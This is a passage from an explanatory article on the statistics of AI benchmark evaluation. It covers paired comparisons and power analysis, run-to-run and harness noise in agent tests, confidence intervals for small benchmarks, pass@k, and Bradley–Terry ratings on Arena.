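The improvement can be larger for two versions of the same model. Wang compared two training runs that started from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), testing both on SWE-bench Verified as training went on. Run B scored higher than run A at every step. An unpaired analysis of a single test showed no meaningful difference. Pairing gave a z-score of 1.7, and averaging each question's scores over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. The data part of the standard error was only about a sixth of the prediction part, so averaging 36 answers per question would cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its value with one answer.

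Two clearly separated training curves are not enough evidence on their own, because every point uses the same questions, so the curves don't show data noise. They are a fair guide only when prediction noise dominates, as it did here.

Averaging also changes what the comparison measures. Training that only makes a model more consistent can raise its average score without improving its majority-vote answers. It may worsen results when a checker can pick one good answer from many, because less varied answers give fewer chances of success. Wang still recommends averaging for most controlled experiments, such as tests of a new model architecture.

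### When repetition buys little

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) reached a less encouraging result. They gave 99 recent programming problems to 16 models, five times each, at a temperature of 0.3. On average, a model had the same outcome, pass or fail, on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, which left little prediction noise to remove. Unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval for a single score by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most.

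This is compatible with Wang's finding, because the temperature was lower and the percentages refer to single scores rather than gaps. For the median model, prediction variance was about 0.34 times data variance. If two such models have success rates that correlate at 0.8 across problems, the gap between them has a data variance of 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4 and a prediction variance of 2 × 0.34 = 0.68, in units of one model's data variance. Unlimited repetition would remove the prediction variance and narrow the gap's interval by 39%.

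Zhou and colleagues also measured the effect of treating all 495 answers as independent. The resulting interval was about half the correct width for a claim about new problems and about twice the correct width for a claim about those 99 problems. With a correct paired analysis, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on their leaderboard could not be statistically distinguished.

### How many items a comparison needs

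Power analysis determines the size of a test before anyone runs it. Let ω² be the data variance of the gap, Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2 Cov(x_A, x_B), and let σ²_A and σ²_B be the two models' average prediction variances. With K_A and K_B answers per item, the paired standard error is

SE = √((ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B)/n).

The gap is significant if it exceeds z_α/2 × SE, where z_α/2 is 1.96 for a 5% false-positive rate. If the true lead is δ, the observed lead varies around δ with the same standard error. To pass the threshold with probability 1 − β, δ must lie z_β standard errors above it, and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power. Hence

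δ = (z_α/2 + z_β) × SE,

or about 2.8 standard errors, the standard that Kotawala applies to leaderboard gaps. This δ is the minimum detectable effect. Substituting the formula for SE and solving for n gives the number of items:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B)/δ².

In Miller's first case, ω² = 1/9 and there is no prediction noise. Detecting a three-point lead then requires 2.8² × (1/9)/0.03², or about 969 items, and Miller concludes that new benchmarks should contain at least 1,000 questions. The second case has 198 items, the size of GPQA-Diamond, and a prediction variance of 1/6 for each model. Raising K from 1 to 10 reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

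Both cases use the value of ω² from Miller's pairing example, which contains an arithmetic error; the correct value is 1/12. With that value, the first case needs 727 items, and the effects in the second become 12.9 and 6.8 points. The assumption of no prediction noise matters far more than this error. With one sampled answer per item, the prediction variances from the second case and Miller's original ω², detecting a three-point difference would take nearly 3,900 items. A test of 1,000 questions is therefore too small for many comparisons that sample one answer per question from each model.

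Wang's rule gives a quicker estimate, because the variance of the gap is p(1 − p) when each model answers once. The table shows the minimum detectable effect, in points, at 80% power.

| Items | Both models near 50% | Both models near 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 11.2 |
| 198 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| 500 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| 5,000 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

These figures are larger than significance thresholds like those in the HumanEval table because a true lead equal to the threshold would reach significance only about half the time. A test with 80% power requires a true lead about 1.4 times the threshold.

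New items are a better use of a fixed number of answers if they cost nothing to write. In Miller's second case, ten answers to each of 198 items bring the detectable effect to 7.5 points, but single answers to 1,980 items would bring it to about 4.2. Good items are expensive, however. Zhou and colleagues calculate the number of answers per item that gives the most precise single score for a given budget:

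K* = √((σ²/Var(x)) × (cost of an item/cost of an answer)).

On their benchmark, collecting more than one answer per problem becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs about 3.5 times as much as an answer, and five answers per problem are optimal when it costs about 88 times as much.

### Repeated runs of agents

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. Small differences between runs can grow along the way. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of a model at temperature 0 that began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning about a software bug. One run then searched a single file and inserted its patch in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

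One study ran three models with two kinds of agent software at two temperatures, ten times each, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. For each of the 12 combinations, the best of the ten scores exceeded the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 points. An improvement of two or three points measured with one run could therefore be due to chance.

The spread between runs is only part of the error. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% with one kind of agent software, and its scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs (prediction noise). The full standard error of a single run is √(0.344 × 0.656/500), or 2.1 points. Since the variances add, the choice of tasks (data noise) also contributes about 1.5 points.

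Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, each agent needs nine runs to detect a two-point improvement and 36 to detect a one-point improvement. These counts apply only to performance on the same 500 tasks, because extra runs don't reduce the noise that comes from the choice of tasks.

Scores vary more between runs on smaller benchmarks. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models with 20 random seeds each. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems worth 3.3 points each. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) reports ten evaluations of one unchanged agent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games. The scores ranged from 43.4 to 55.4, with a standard deviation of 4.0.

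### Prompts, agent software and hardware

Repeating a test can't show the effect of a choice that stays the same in every run, such as the wording of the prompt. It shifts many scores together, so larger samples don't average it out. Giving both models the same setup removes from the comparison any shift they share, but the setup may still suit one of them better.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered prompts without changing their meaning, for example by adding typos, extra spaces or a persona. The worst change to individual words lowered scores on six multiple-choice benchmarks by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5. A single alteration changed the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases. These results probably overstate the effect of wording, since each model answered each version only once, so some score differences were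 ordinary prediction noise. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for an open OpenAI model with high reasoning effort, the model's scores on GPQA-Diamond ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs of one setup varied about as much.

The agent software, often called a scaffold or harness, has a larger effect. It gives the model its tools, manages its memory and controls when it retries. According to Epoch AI, changing this software moves scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, which is more than many of the gaps between models on leaderboards. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark, on which the top six models were within 4.9 points of each other under standard software. One of them,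 Claude Opus 4.5, rose from 45.9% to 55.4% when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment in which they tested every combination of three models and three versions of the agent software twice on 100 tasks. Changing the software moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved it by 2.5 to 5. In six of the nine comparisons of two models under two software versions, the models' order reversed. This is weak evidence that different software suits different models, because three equally good models would produce 4.5 reversals on average by chance. The large effect of the software is more convincing, although they chose models with similar scores and software that ranged from deliberately minimal to full-featured.

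Hardware also affects scores, because agents run programs as they work. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a test of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six settings for computing resources. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement of the benchmark's recommended resources (p < 0.01). Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%.

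Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra resources prevented crashes but left the score within the noise, mostly because the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure failures fell by only 1.6 points, since the agent could now install large software packages or run tests that need a lot of memory. A generous limit thus favours models that rely on heavy tools over those that write lean code, and a strict limit does the reverse. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten attempts each.

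Time limits can also affect scores. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because of network traffic, though they did not measure this. They advise scepticism about leads below 3 points unless the hardware setups are documented and matched. That threshold is too lenient for single runs. Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100 tasks, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points even on identical hardware.

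The company that serves a model can also affect its score. Epoch AI found differences between providers for every open model it tested on GPQA-Diamond. Some providers cut answers short or returned errors, which counted as failures.

### Training seeds

The same training method produces a different model each time the random seed changes, because the seed determines details such as the starting weights and the order of the training data. This variation matters to a researcher who claims that one training method beats another, but a buyer choosing between two finished models can ignore it.

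This variation differs widely in size. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), in which AI agents tried to improve a small language model, reports standard deviations across three seeds that are mostly between one and three points, but 6.9 for one agent's results on code. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a 1,000-item test implies a sampling error of ±3.4 points, and variation between training runs was roughly twice that. By contrast, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 for three seeds of a three-billion-parameter model, and the new method gained between 1.7 and 1.9 points each time. On a grammar test, however, the method's effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single seed could have suggested either a loss or a gain.

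Wang tested pairs of models that differed only in their seed. On one question-answering benchmark, significant differences appeared more often than chance in the choice of questions would explain, and on HellaSwag they appeared less often. The spread between seeds and a standard error calculated from the questions therefore can't replace each other.

Training a large model several times is often too expensive. *Signal and Noise* (2025) offers a cheaper indicator, the variation in score between the last few checkpoints of one training run. This variation accounted for 82% of the differences between benchmarks in noise from random starting weights, and 86% of the differences in noise from data order. Researchers can use it to identify benchmarks on which a small gain is likely to be noise, but not to determine whether their one training run scored unusually well by chance.

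## Small benchmarks: bootstrap, exact and Bayesian intervals

Suppose a model solves all 30 problems on a mathematics test. The textbook standard error is √(1 × 0/30), or zero, so the 95% interval runs from 100% to 100%. This interval is too narrow. It excludes a true success rate of 95% on similar problems, even though a model with that rate would solve all 30 about one time in five.

Small tests are common because good questions are expensive. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) give examples such as MLE-bench, with 75 machine-learning competitions, and FrontierMath, with around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. They calculated textbook intervals, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), for real models on a 20-question test of tool use and on 15 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. Some of the intervals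 had zero width and others extended past 100%.

### Why the normal approximation fails

The textbook interval relies on two approximations. The first is that scores on repeated tests would follow a symmetric bell curve. A model with a true success rate of 90% solves 27 of 30 problems on average. It can score at most three above this average but many more below it, so the actual distribution is lopsided.

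The second approximation is to calculate the standard error from the observed score, because nobody knows the true rate. A lucky sample then both raises the score and shrinks the standard error. If the same model solves 29 problems, its interval runs from 90.2% to 103.1% and misses the true rate of 90%. Over all possible scores, the supposed 95% interval contains the true rate only 81% of the time.

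The number of errors matters as well as the number of items. On any test with at least 14 items, even one with 1,000, the upper limit exceeds 100% whenever the model gets one, two or three items wrong.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces the formula with simulation. For the earlier comparison of models A and B on 500 tasks, it works as follows:

1. Draw 500 tasks at random from the original 500, with replacement, so that some tasks appear several times and others not at all.
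2. Calculate A's average minus B's average on the drawn tasks.
3. Repeat both steps 10,000 times and sort the resulting gaps.
4. Use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the 95% interval.

The analysis is paired because both models' scores on an item are drawn together. The interval runs from about −0.2 to +6.2 points, almost the same as the one from the paired formula. If the items come in clusters, the analyst draws whole clusters. If each model answered every item several times, the analyst includes all the answers to each drawn item.

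Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for an ordinary average over many questions, although OpenAI's evaluation software uses it. With unlimited resamples, the bootstrap standard error of an average over n questions equals the textbook standard error multiplied by √((n − 1)/n), so the extra computation adds no information.

Miller makes an exception for complicated metrics and sampling schemes. One such metric is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that the model was right to flag) with recall (the share of relevant items that it flagged):

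F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN),

where TP, FP and FN count the true positives, false positives and false negatives. F1 is not an average of marks, so the usual standard error doesn't apply. Statisticians can derive an approximate formula, but they need a new one for each metric, whereas the bootstrap only requires recalculating the metric on each redraw. The same convenience explains its use for ratings based on human preferences. It also suits designs with several stages, because the analyst can redraw passages, then questions, then answers.

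The bootstrap can't supply information that the sample lacks. If a model solved all 30 problems, every resample also contains 30 successes, so the interval has zero width. If the benchmark's questions come in clusters, resampling them individually understates the standard error, as the unclustered formula does. The ordinary bootstrap can also fail for the best score among many models, so some analysts draw samples smaller than the original (the m-out-of-N bootstrap).

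With few items, a bootstrap interval can exclude zero even when the difference is not significant under an exact test. Suppose A solves all 30 problems and B solves 26. The bootstrap interval for A's lead runs from +3.3 to +26.7 points. The models disagree on only four problems, so the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125. The sample contains no problem that only B solved, so no resample can contain one, and the bootstrap interval doesn't account for the chance that such problems exist.

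### Three better intervals for one score

The Wilson interval, which the statistician E. B. Wilson published in 1927, keeps the normal approximation but corrects the standard error. It contains every true rate θ for which the observed score p lies within z = 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from θ instead of p:

|p − θ| ≤ z √(θ(1 − θ)/N).

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in θ, whose solutions are the two limits:

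(p + z²/2N ± (z/2N) √(4Np(1 − p) + z²))/(1 + z²/N).

With 27 of 30 correct, the interval runs from 74.4% to 96.5%, with its centre at 85.5%. The centre is about the score the model would have if it had answered four more items and got two of them right.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit, 73.5%, is the true rate at which a model would have a 2.5% chance of solving 27 or more problems. Its upper limit, 97.9%, is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of solving 27 or fewer. The coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate, but it is often higher, which makes the interval wider than necessary.

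The Beta-Binomial interval is Bayesian. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what is known about the true rate before the test. A uniform prior treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After S successes in N attempts, Bayes' rule turns it into the posterior distribution

Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S),

here Beta(28, 4). The middle 95% of this distribution runs from 74.2% to 96.4%. Statisticians call this a credible interval. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside it, which is what many people wrongly believe about confidence intervals.

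| Method | 27 of 30 correct | 30 of 30 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 79.3% to 100.7% | 100% to 100% |
| Bootstrap | 76.7% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 74.4% to 96.5% | 88.6% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 73.5% to 97.9% | 88.4% to 100% |
| Beta-Binomial, uniform prior | 74.2% to 96.4% | 88.8% to 99.9% |

A perfect score also allows a calculation simple enough to do mentally. If a model fails each item with probability p, it gets through n independent items without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability drops to 5%:

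(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. After 30 successes in 30 attempts, the failure rate could still be about 10% (9.5% without the approximation). The Clopper–Pearson lower limit of 88.4% on the success rate is slightly more conservative because it allows 2.5% error on each side instead of 5% on one. The rule is also useful in safety tests in which a model never misbehaves.

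### Coverage in simulations

Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on simulated benchmarks, for which they knew the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies from a uniform distribution and, for each one, generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 in all. They then counted how often each method's interval contained the true accuracy.

The textbook 95% interval for a single model's accuracy on 100 independent questions contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Coverage was worse with fewer questions, and bootstrap intervals also had less than 95% coverage. Wilson and Beta-Binomial intervals had close to 95% coverage at every sample size, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were too wide.

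Comparisons of two models gave similar results. When the models' answers were independent, textbook intervals for the gap had coverage far below 95% in small samples. Using Student's t-distribution, the usual correction for small samples, improved coverage but could produce intervals more than 100 percentage points wide. When both models answered the same questions, every non-Bayesian method tested had poor coverage in small samples. The paper's Bayesian method for paired answers draws 10,000 combinations of two accuracies and a correlation from the prior. It then weights each combination by how well it explains four counts: the questions that both models got right, that only the first got right, that only the second got right, and that neither got right.

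In the simulations of clustered questions, each cluster had its own accuracy, scattered around the model's overall accuracy. Even Miller's clustered standard error gave intervals with poor coverage in small samples, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters came close to 95% coverage. The simulated clustering was strong. At the average value of the parameter that controls it, the scores on two questions from the same cluster have a correlation of 0.5. Miller's figures imply about the same correlation for DROP, but only 0.1 for RACE-H.

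Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Beta-Binomial intervals for a single model, and Bayesian intervals for comparisons between models, clustered questions and F1 scores. The bootstrap is convenient for F1, but its intervals were too narrow in small samples.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) repeated the comparison with more methods. One set of tests used simulated marks. Another drew small random samples from real models' results on larger benchmarks and treated the full benchmark's average as the true value. The table shows how often 95% intervals contained the true value for right-or-wrong marks.

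| Interval | Simulated, 30 items | Simulated, 100 items | Real results, 30 items | Real results, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score: textbook | 80.3% | 91.3% | 90.7% | 94.9% |
| One score: bootstrap | 79.7% | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.3% |
| One score: Wilson | 95.9% | 94.6% | 95.6% | 96.2% |
| Paired gap: bootstrap | 76.4% | 88.6% | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| Paired gap: Bayesian | 98.0% | 95.7% | 96.6% | 96.2% |
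| Paired gap: Bonett–Price | 98.3% | 96.7% | 97.5% | 96.8% |

Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. But the simulations exaggerate the problem for typical benchmarks, because seven of the 12 success rates simulated for single scores were at most 10% or at least 90%. On real results, bootstrap intervals were clearly too narrow with 30 items but about right with 100.

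For the gap between two models, Arawjo prefers the Bonett–Price interval to the Bayesian one of Bowyer and colleagues. In the worst simulated case its coverage was 91.7%, compared with 89.0%, and it is a simple formula. With b items that only A solved and c that only B solved, the analyst adds one to each count and two to the number of items:

p_A = (b + 1)/(N + 2), p_B = (c + 1)/(N + 2),

and the interval is

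p_A − p_B ± 1.96 √((p_A + p_B − (p_A − p_B)²)/(N + 2)).

When A solves 30 problems and B solves 26 of them, the interval runs from −1.9 to +26.9 points. It includes zero, which agrees with the exact test but not with the bootstrap. The extra caution reduces power somewhat. In the simulations, the Bonett–Price interval detected 20% of real differences and the Bayesian interval detected 24%.

For partial-credit scores, Arawjo recommends calculating a t-based interval on the log-odds scale and converting it back, which keeps the limits between 0 and 100%. Its coverage was close to 95% with 15 or more items. His software, evalstats, chooses among these methods automatically and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

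### Where the prior matters

Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies in their main simulations from the same distribution that the prior assumed. This favours the Bayesian methods because it guarantees coverage close to 95% on average, apart from computational error. They therefore repeated the tests with true accuracies concentrated around 17%, 50% or 83%, while keeping the uniform prior. The Bayesian intervals for a single score became too wide, but this problem quickly shrank as the number of questions grew. They also ran tests with the accuracies of two models fixed at chosen values. The paired Bayesian and textbook intervals had very similar coverage when the models were equally good, and the Bayesian advantage appeared mainly when the models differed greatly in accuracy. The Bayesian methods therefore do less to prevent false positives between closely matched models than the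 main results suggest.

A Bayesian analysis can also give the probability that A is better than B, which a p-value does not. But this probability can depend heavily on the prior. In the example with four disagreements, all in A's favour, let q be the probability that a disagreement favours A. With a uniform prior on q, the posterior is Beta(5, 1), and the probability that A is better (q above one half) is 97%. A more sceptical analyst might expect two leading models to be nearly equal and choose the prior Beta(10, 10), which is equivalent to starting from the uniform prior and seeing nine disagreements in each direction. With this prior, the same four disagreements give a probability of 80%.

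Independent uniform priors on two models' accuracies imply an expected absolute gap of 33 percentage points, which is unrealistic for two successive versions of one model. Analysts who report a probability that one model is better should therefore state the prior and show how that probability changes under a more sceptical one.

### Benchmarks with thousands of items

Bowyer and colleagues accept the textbook method for benchmarks with thousands of questions but decline to specify a minimum number. If a model gets 750 of 1,000 questions right, the textbook interval is 72.3% to 77.7% and the Wilson interval is 72.2% to 77.6%, so the choice makes no practical difference.

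Large benchmarks can still have small effective samples. If a model gets 998 of 1,000 questions right, the upper limit for its error rate is 0.48% by the textbook method and 0.73% by Wilson's. A paired comparison depends on the number of questions on which the two models disagree, and one pair in Kotawala's data disagreed on only 52 of 12,032. A benchmark with thousands of questions may also have only about a dozen clusters.

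Bowyer and colleagues also recommend analyzing each sub-task of a large benchmark separately, because questions from different sub-tasks don't have the same distribution. This is good advice for sub-task scores, but it is too strict for the overall average if the benchmark gives each sub-task a fixed share of the questions. The ordinary standard error is then usually slightly too large, because it includes differences between sub-tasks that would not vary from one sample to another.

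Arawjo found that the paired version of the Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 items. A likely reason is that more data make the posterior narrower, so fewer of the 10,000 random draws from the prior fall where the posterior is concentrated.

### Repeated attempts and pass@k

Many reports on mathematics and coding models use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) argues that pass@k gives unstable rankings when each model makes only a few attempts, and proposes a Bayesian estimate of the average success rate instead.

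Suppose a model makes N attempts at each of M problems and solves problem i in cᵢ of them. With a uniform prior for each problem, the estimated success rate on problem i is

pᵢ = (cᵢ + 1)/(N + 2).

The model's overall estimate μ is the average of these rates, and its uncertainty is

σ = √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/(M²(N + 3))).

For two models, Hariri and colleagues calculate z = |μ_A − μ_B|/√(σ_A² + σ_B²). The area under the standard normal curve to the left of z is the probability that the model with the higher estimate is truly better, so a z of 1.645 gives 95%. The formula needs no correction for pairing, because the problems are fixed and the remaining random variation in one model's answers is independent of the other's.

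In one simulation, two models had true averages of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 problems. With 80 attempts per problem, the estimates put the models in the right order 83.7% of the time. Reaching 95% confidence took about 199 attempts per problem, or nearly 6,000 answers from each model.

This confidence applies only to those 30 problems, because σ leaves out data noise. If the difference between two models' success rates varied from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 20 points, the choice of 30 problems alone would contribute a standard error of 20/√30, or 3.7 points. More attempts at the same problems would not reduce this error, so they could not establish a lead of 1.3 points on similar problems.

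Hariri and colleagues also ranked 11 real models on four mathematics competitions, with 80 attempts per problem. On HMMT 2025, their method's ranking settled after an average of 44 attempts, compared with about 70 for the best version of pass@k. On BrUMO 2025, the averages were 27 and 49. On AIME 2025, their method's ranking often did not settle within 80 attempts.

Hariri and colleagues prove that, with uniform priors, the method always ranks models in the same order as their average scores, so its faster convergence doesn't come from Bayesian statistics. They also judged every method by how soon it matched the ranking by average score over 80 attempts, which puts pass@k at a disadvantage because it measures something other than average score. Pass@k remains the relevant measure when a reliable checker can pick out the successful attempt, as with formal proofs.

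The uniform priors also distort the estimates when there are few attempts. If a model solves all 30 problems on its only attempt at each, every pᵢ is estimated at 2/3, and the 95% interval for the average runs from 58% to 75%. This happens because thirty separate uniform priors amount to a strong assumption that the average is near 50%. With 80 successful attempts per problem, the estimate rises to 98.8%. Hariri and colleagues show how to convert the results back to the ordinary average and its uncertainty, which are safer to use when N is small.

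Results from an earlier version of a model can provide a better prior. In their simulations, adding a few attempts by the old version improved early rankings of the new ones, but adding 16 eventually made the rankings less accurate than a uniform prior did. Hierarchical Bayesian models remove the need to choose how many old attempts to add, because they learn from the data how much success rates vary between problems. Bowyer and colleagues suggest the same kind of model for error bars on pass@k itself.

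## Ratings from pairwise preferences and the Bradley–Terry model

Many AI tasks, such as writing a poem, have no answer key, but people can say which of two responses they prefer. The best-known leaderboard built on such preferences opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A user types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the user votes for one answer or declares a tie.

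Each vote compares two models on the same prompt, so a hard prompt doesn't disadvantage either one. But the models face different opponents, and winning 60% of votes against weak models is less impressive than winning 60% against strong ones. A rating system has to put results against different opponents on one scale.

### From votes to strengths

The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. It gives each competitor i a strength θᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j to

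P(i beats j) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ) = 1/(1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

Equal strengths give 50%, and the difference in strength is the logarithm of the odds of winning. (The Rasch model for test questions has the same form, with a question in place of one competitor.)

Analysts choose the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. Let yₙ be 1 if the first model wins vote n and 0 if the second does. The analyst maximises the log-likelihood

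Σₙ [yₙ ln σ(θᵢ − θⱼ) + (1 − yₙ) ln(1 − σ(θᵢ − θⱼ))],

where i and j are the two models in vote n. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a survey, point out that this is an ordinary logistic regression. Each vote has a predictor of +1 for one model, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest.

Adding the same amount to every model's strength leaves the differences between models, and so the win probabilities, unchanged. The votes therefore determine only those differences, and analysts have to fix a reference point, such as an average strength of zero. Arena instead fixed the score of one older model, Mixtral-8x7b-instruct, at 1,114. A chain of comparisons must also link all the models. If no model in one group is ever compared with a model in another, the votes contain no information on which group is stronger.

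### What a gap in points means

Arena reports strengths on a scale borrowed from chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The conversion is

R = (400/ln 10) × θ ≈ 173.7 × θ,

plus a constant. (Some accounts of Arena's method multiply θ by 400, which gives the same scale only if θ is in base-10 logarithms.) The table gives the win rate that each gap implies, ignoring ties. The last column shows how many direct votes between the two models it takes for an observed gap of that size to be significant at the 5% level.

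| Gap (points) | Win rate | Direct votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | 18,500 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,600 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 1,200 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 190 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 50 |

Suppose that model A wins 60 of 100 votes against model B. The estimated gap in strength is ln(60/40) = 0.405, or 70 points. Its standard error is

1/√(n p(1 − p)) = 1/√(100 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.204,

or 35 points. The 95% interval is therefore 70 ± 70 points, running from just above zero to about 140. A's true win rate could be anywhere from barely over 50% to 69%. The exact sign test gives a p-value of 0.057, so even the direction of the gap is in some doubt.

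For small gaps, the standard error is about 347/√n points, and setting 1.96 standard errors equal to 5 points gives the 18,500 votes in the first row. The vote counts in the table are the minimum for significance when the observed gap equals the true one. Reaching 80% power takes about twice as many votes.

Few pairs of models have that many direct votes, but votes against shared opponents also help. If A and B have each faced C, the gap between A and B is the difference between their estimated gaps to C, and the variances of those two estimates add. If the models are closely matched, 100 votes between A and C and 100 between B and C provide as much information as 50 direct votes between A and B. Models with many opponents have many such indirect comparisons. If A and B each face a large field of similar strength, each needs about 37,000 votes in total for a five-point gap to be significant.

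### Ties and game-by-game updating

The basic Bradley–Terry model cannot represent ties, which are common. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, analysed about 1.37 million Arena comparisons among 129 models and found that 20.4% were ties. Arena has counted each tie as half a win and half a loss, which its software implements by giving a decisive vote a weight of two and entering a tie as one win and one loss. Another option is to drop the ties.

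Dropping ties instead of counting them as half-wins affects the size of the gap more than the strength of the evidence. Suppose that A wins 45 votes and loses 25, with 30 ties. Counting ties as half-wins gives A 60% and a lead of 70 points. Dropping them gives A 45 of 70, or 64%, and a lead of 102 points. But the standard error also rises, from 29 points to 43, so the z-score is about 2.4 either way.

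Statisticians have also extended the model to predict ties. In the Rao–Kupper version, a voter declares a tie when the perceived difference between the answers is below a threshold. Ameli and colleagues found that a single threshold for all pairs left errors of more than 10% in the predicted ties. Letting the threshold vary from pair to pair in a restricted way reduced the errors by two orders of magnitude. The better fit had little effect on the top ranks, which stayed stable across the 12 statistical models they compared, but lower ranks changed more.

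People often call these scores Elo ratings, after the chess system, but Elo's method works differently. It updates both ratings after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result),

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K controls the size of the step. Suppose that two models start level, K is 32 and each wins one game. The winner of the second game finishes about 3 points ahead, because its victory came when it was the lower-rated model. The Bradley–Terry estimate is a tie in either order. Giving recent games more influence makes sense for chess players, whose strength changes. A fixed version of an AI model doesn't improve between votes, so the order of its games carries no information.

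### Intervals for ratings

The bootstrap works for ratings as it does for scores, except that the analyst refits all the strengths to each redrawn set of votes. This takes a lot of computation with millions of votes, so Arena replaced the bootstrap with a formula in July 2025. The formula gave nearly identical intervals, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

The formula is the robust or "sandwich" variance. Let gₙ be the slope of vote n's contribution to the log-likelihood, and H the curvature of the whole. Then

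Var(θ̂) ≈ H⁻¹ (Σₙ gₙgₙᵀ) H⁻¹.

The outer terms show how sharply the likelihood peaks, and the middle term measures how much the individual votes actually vary. When the model is correct and each vote has equal weight, the middle term roughly equals H and the formula reduces to the textbook H⁻¹. Ties break this equality. In the example with 30 ties, software that enters every vote as two games has 120 wins and 80 losses, and a textbook standard error of 25 points. But there were only 100 votes. The sandwich formula uses their actual spread:

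√(45 × 0.4² + 25 × 0.6² + 30 × 0.1²)/(100 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.169,

or 29 points.

Neither method accounts for dependence between votes unless the analyst adds it. Votes from one person or one conversation form a cluster, like questions about one passage. Resampling whole users instead of single votes would allow for this. Arena deals with part of the problem by removing surplus copies of very common prompts and discarding users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. The prompt filter eliminated about 10% of votes when Arena strengthened it in July 2025.

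### Arena's current method

Arena now lists a raw rank and a rank spread for each model. The raw rank is the model's position by score, with no ties. The rank spread is a range based on the models' 95% intervals. The best rank in that range is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit exceeds the model's lower limit.

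Suppose that three models score 1,500, 1,492 and 1,480, each ± 5 points. The top two intervals overlap, so both models have a spread of 1–2. The third interval lies below the others, so its model ranks third. But two scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. If the errors are independent, the eight-point gap between the top two models has a standard error of 3.6 points and a p-value of 0.03. Arena's spreads are therefore often wider than the evidence for a single pair requires. They also don't guarantee an error rate for the whole table, because that requires simultaneous intervals.

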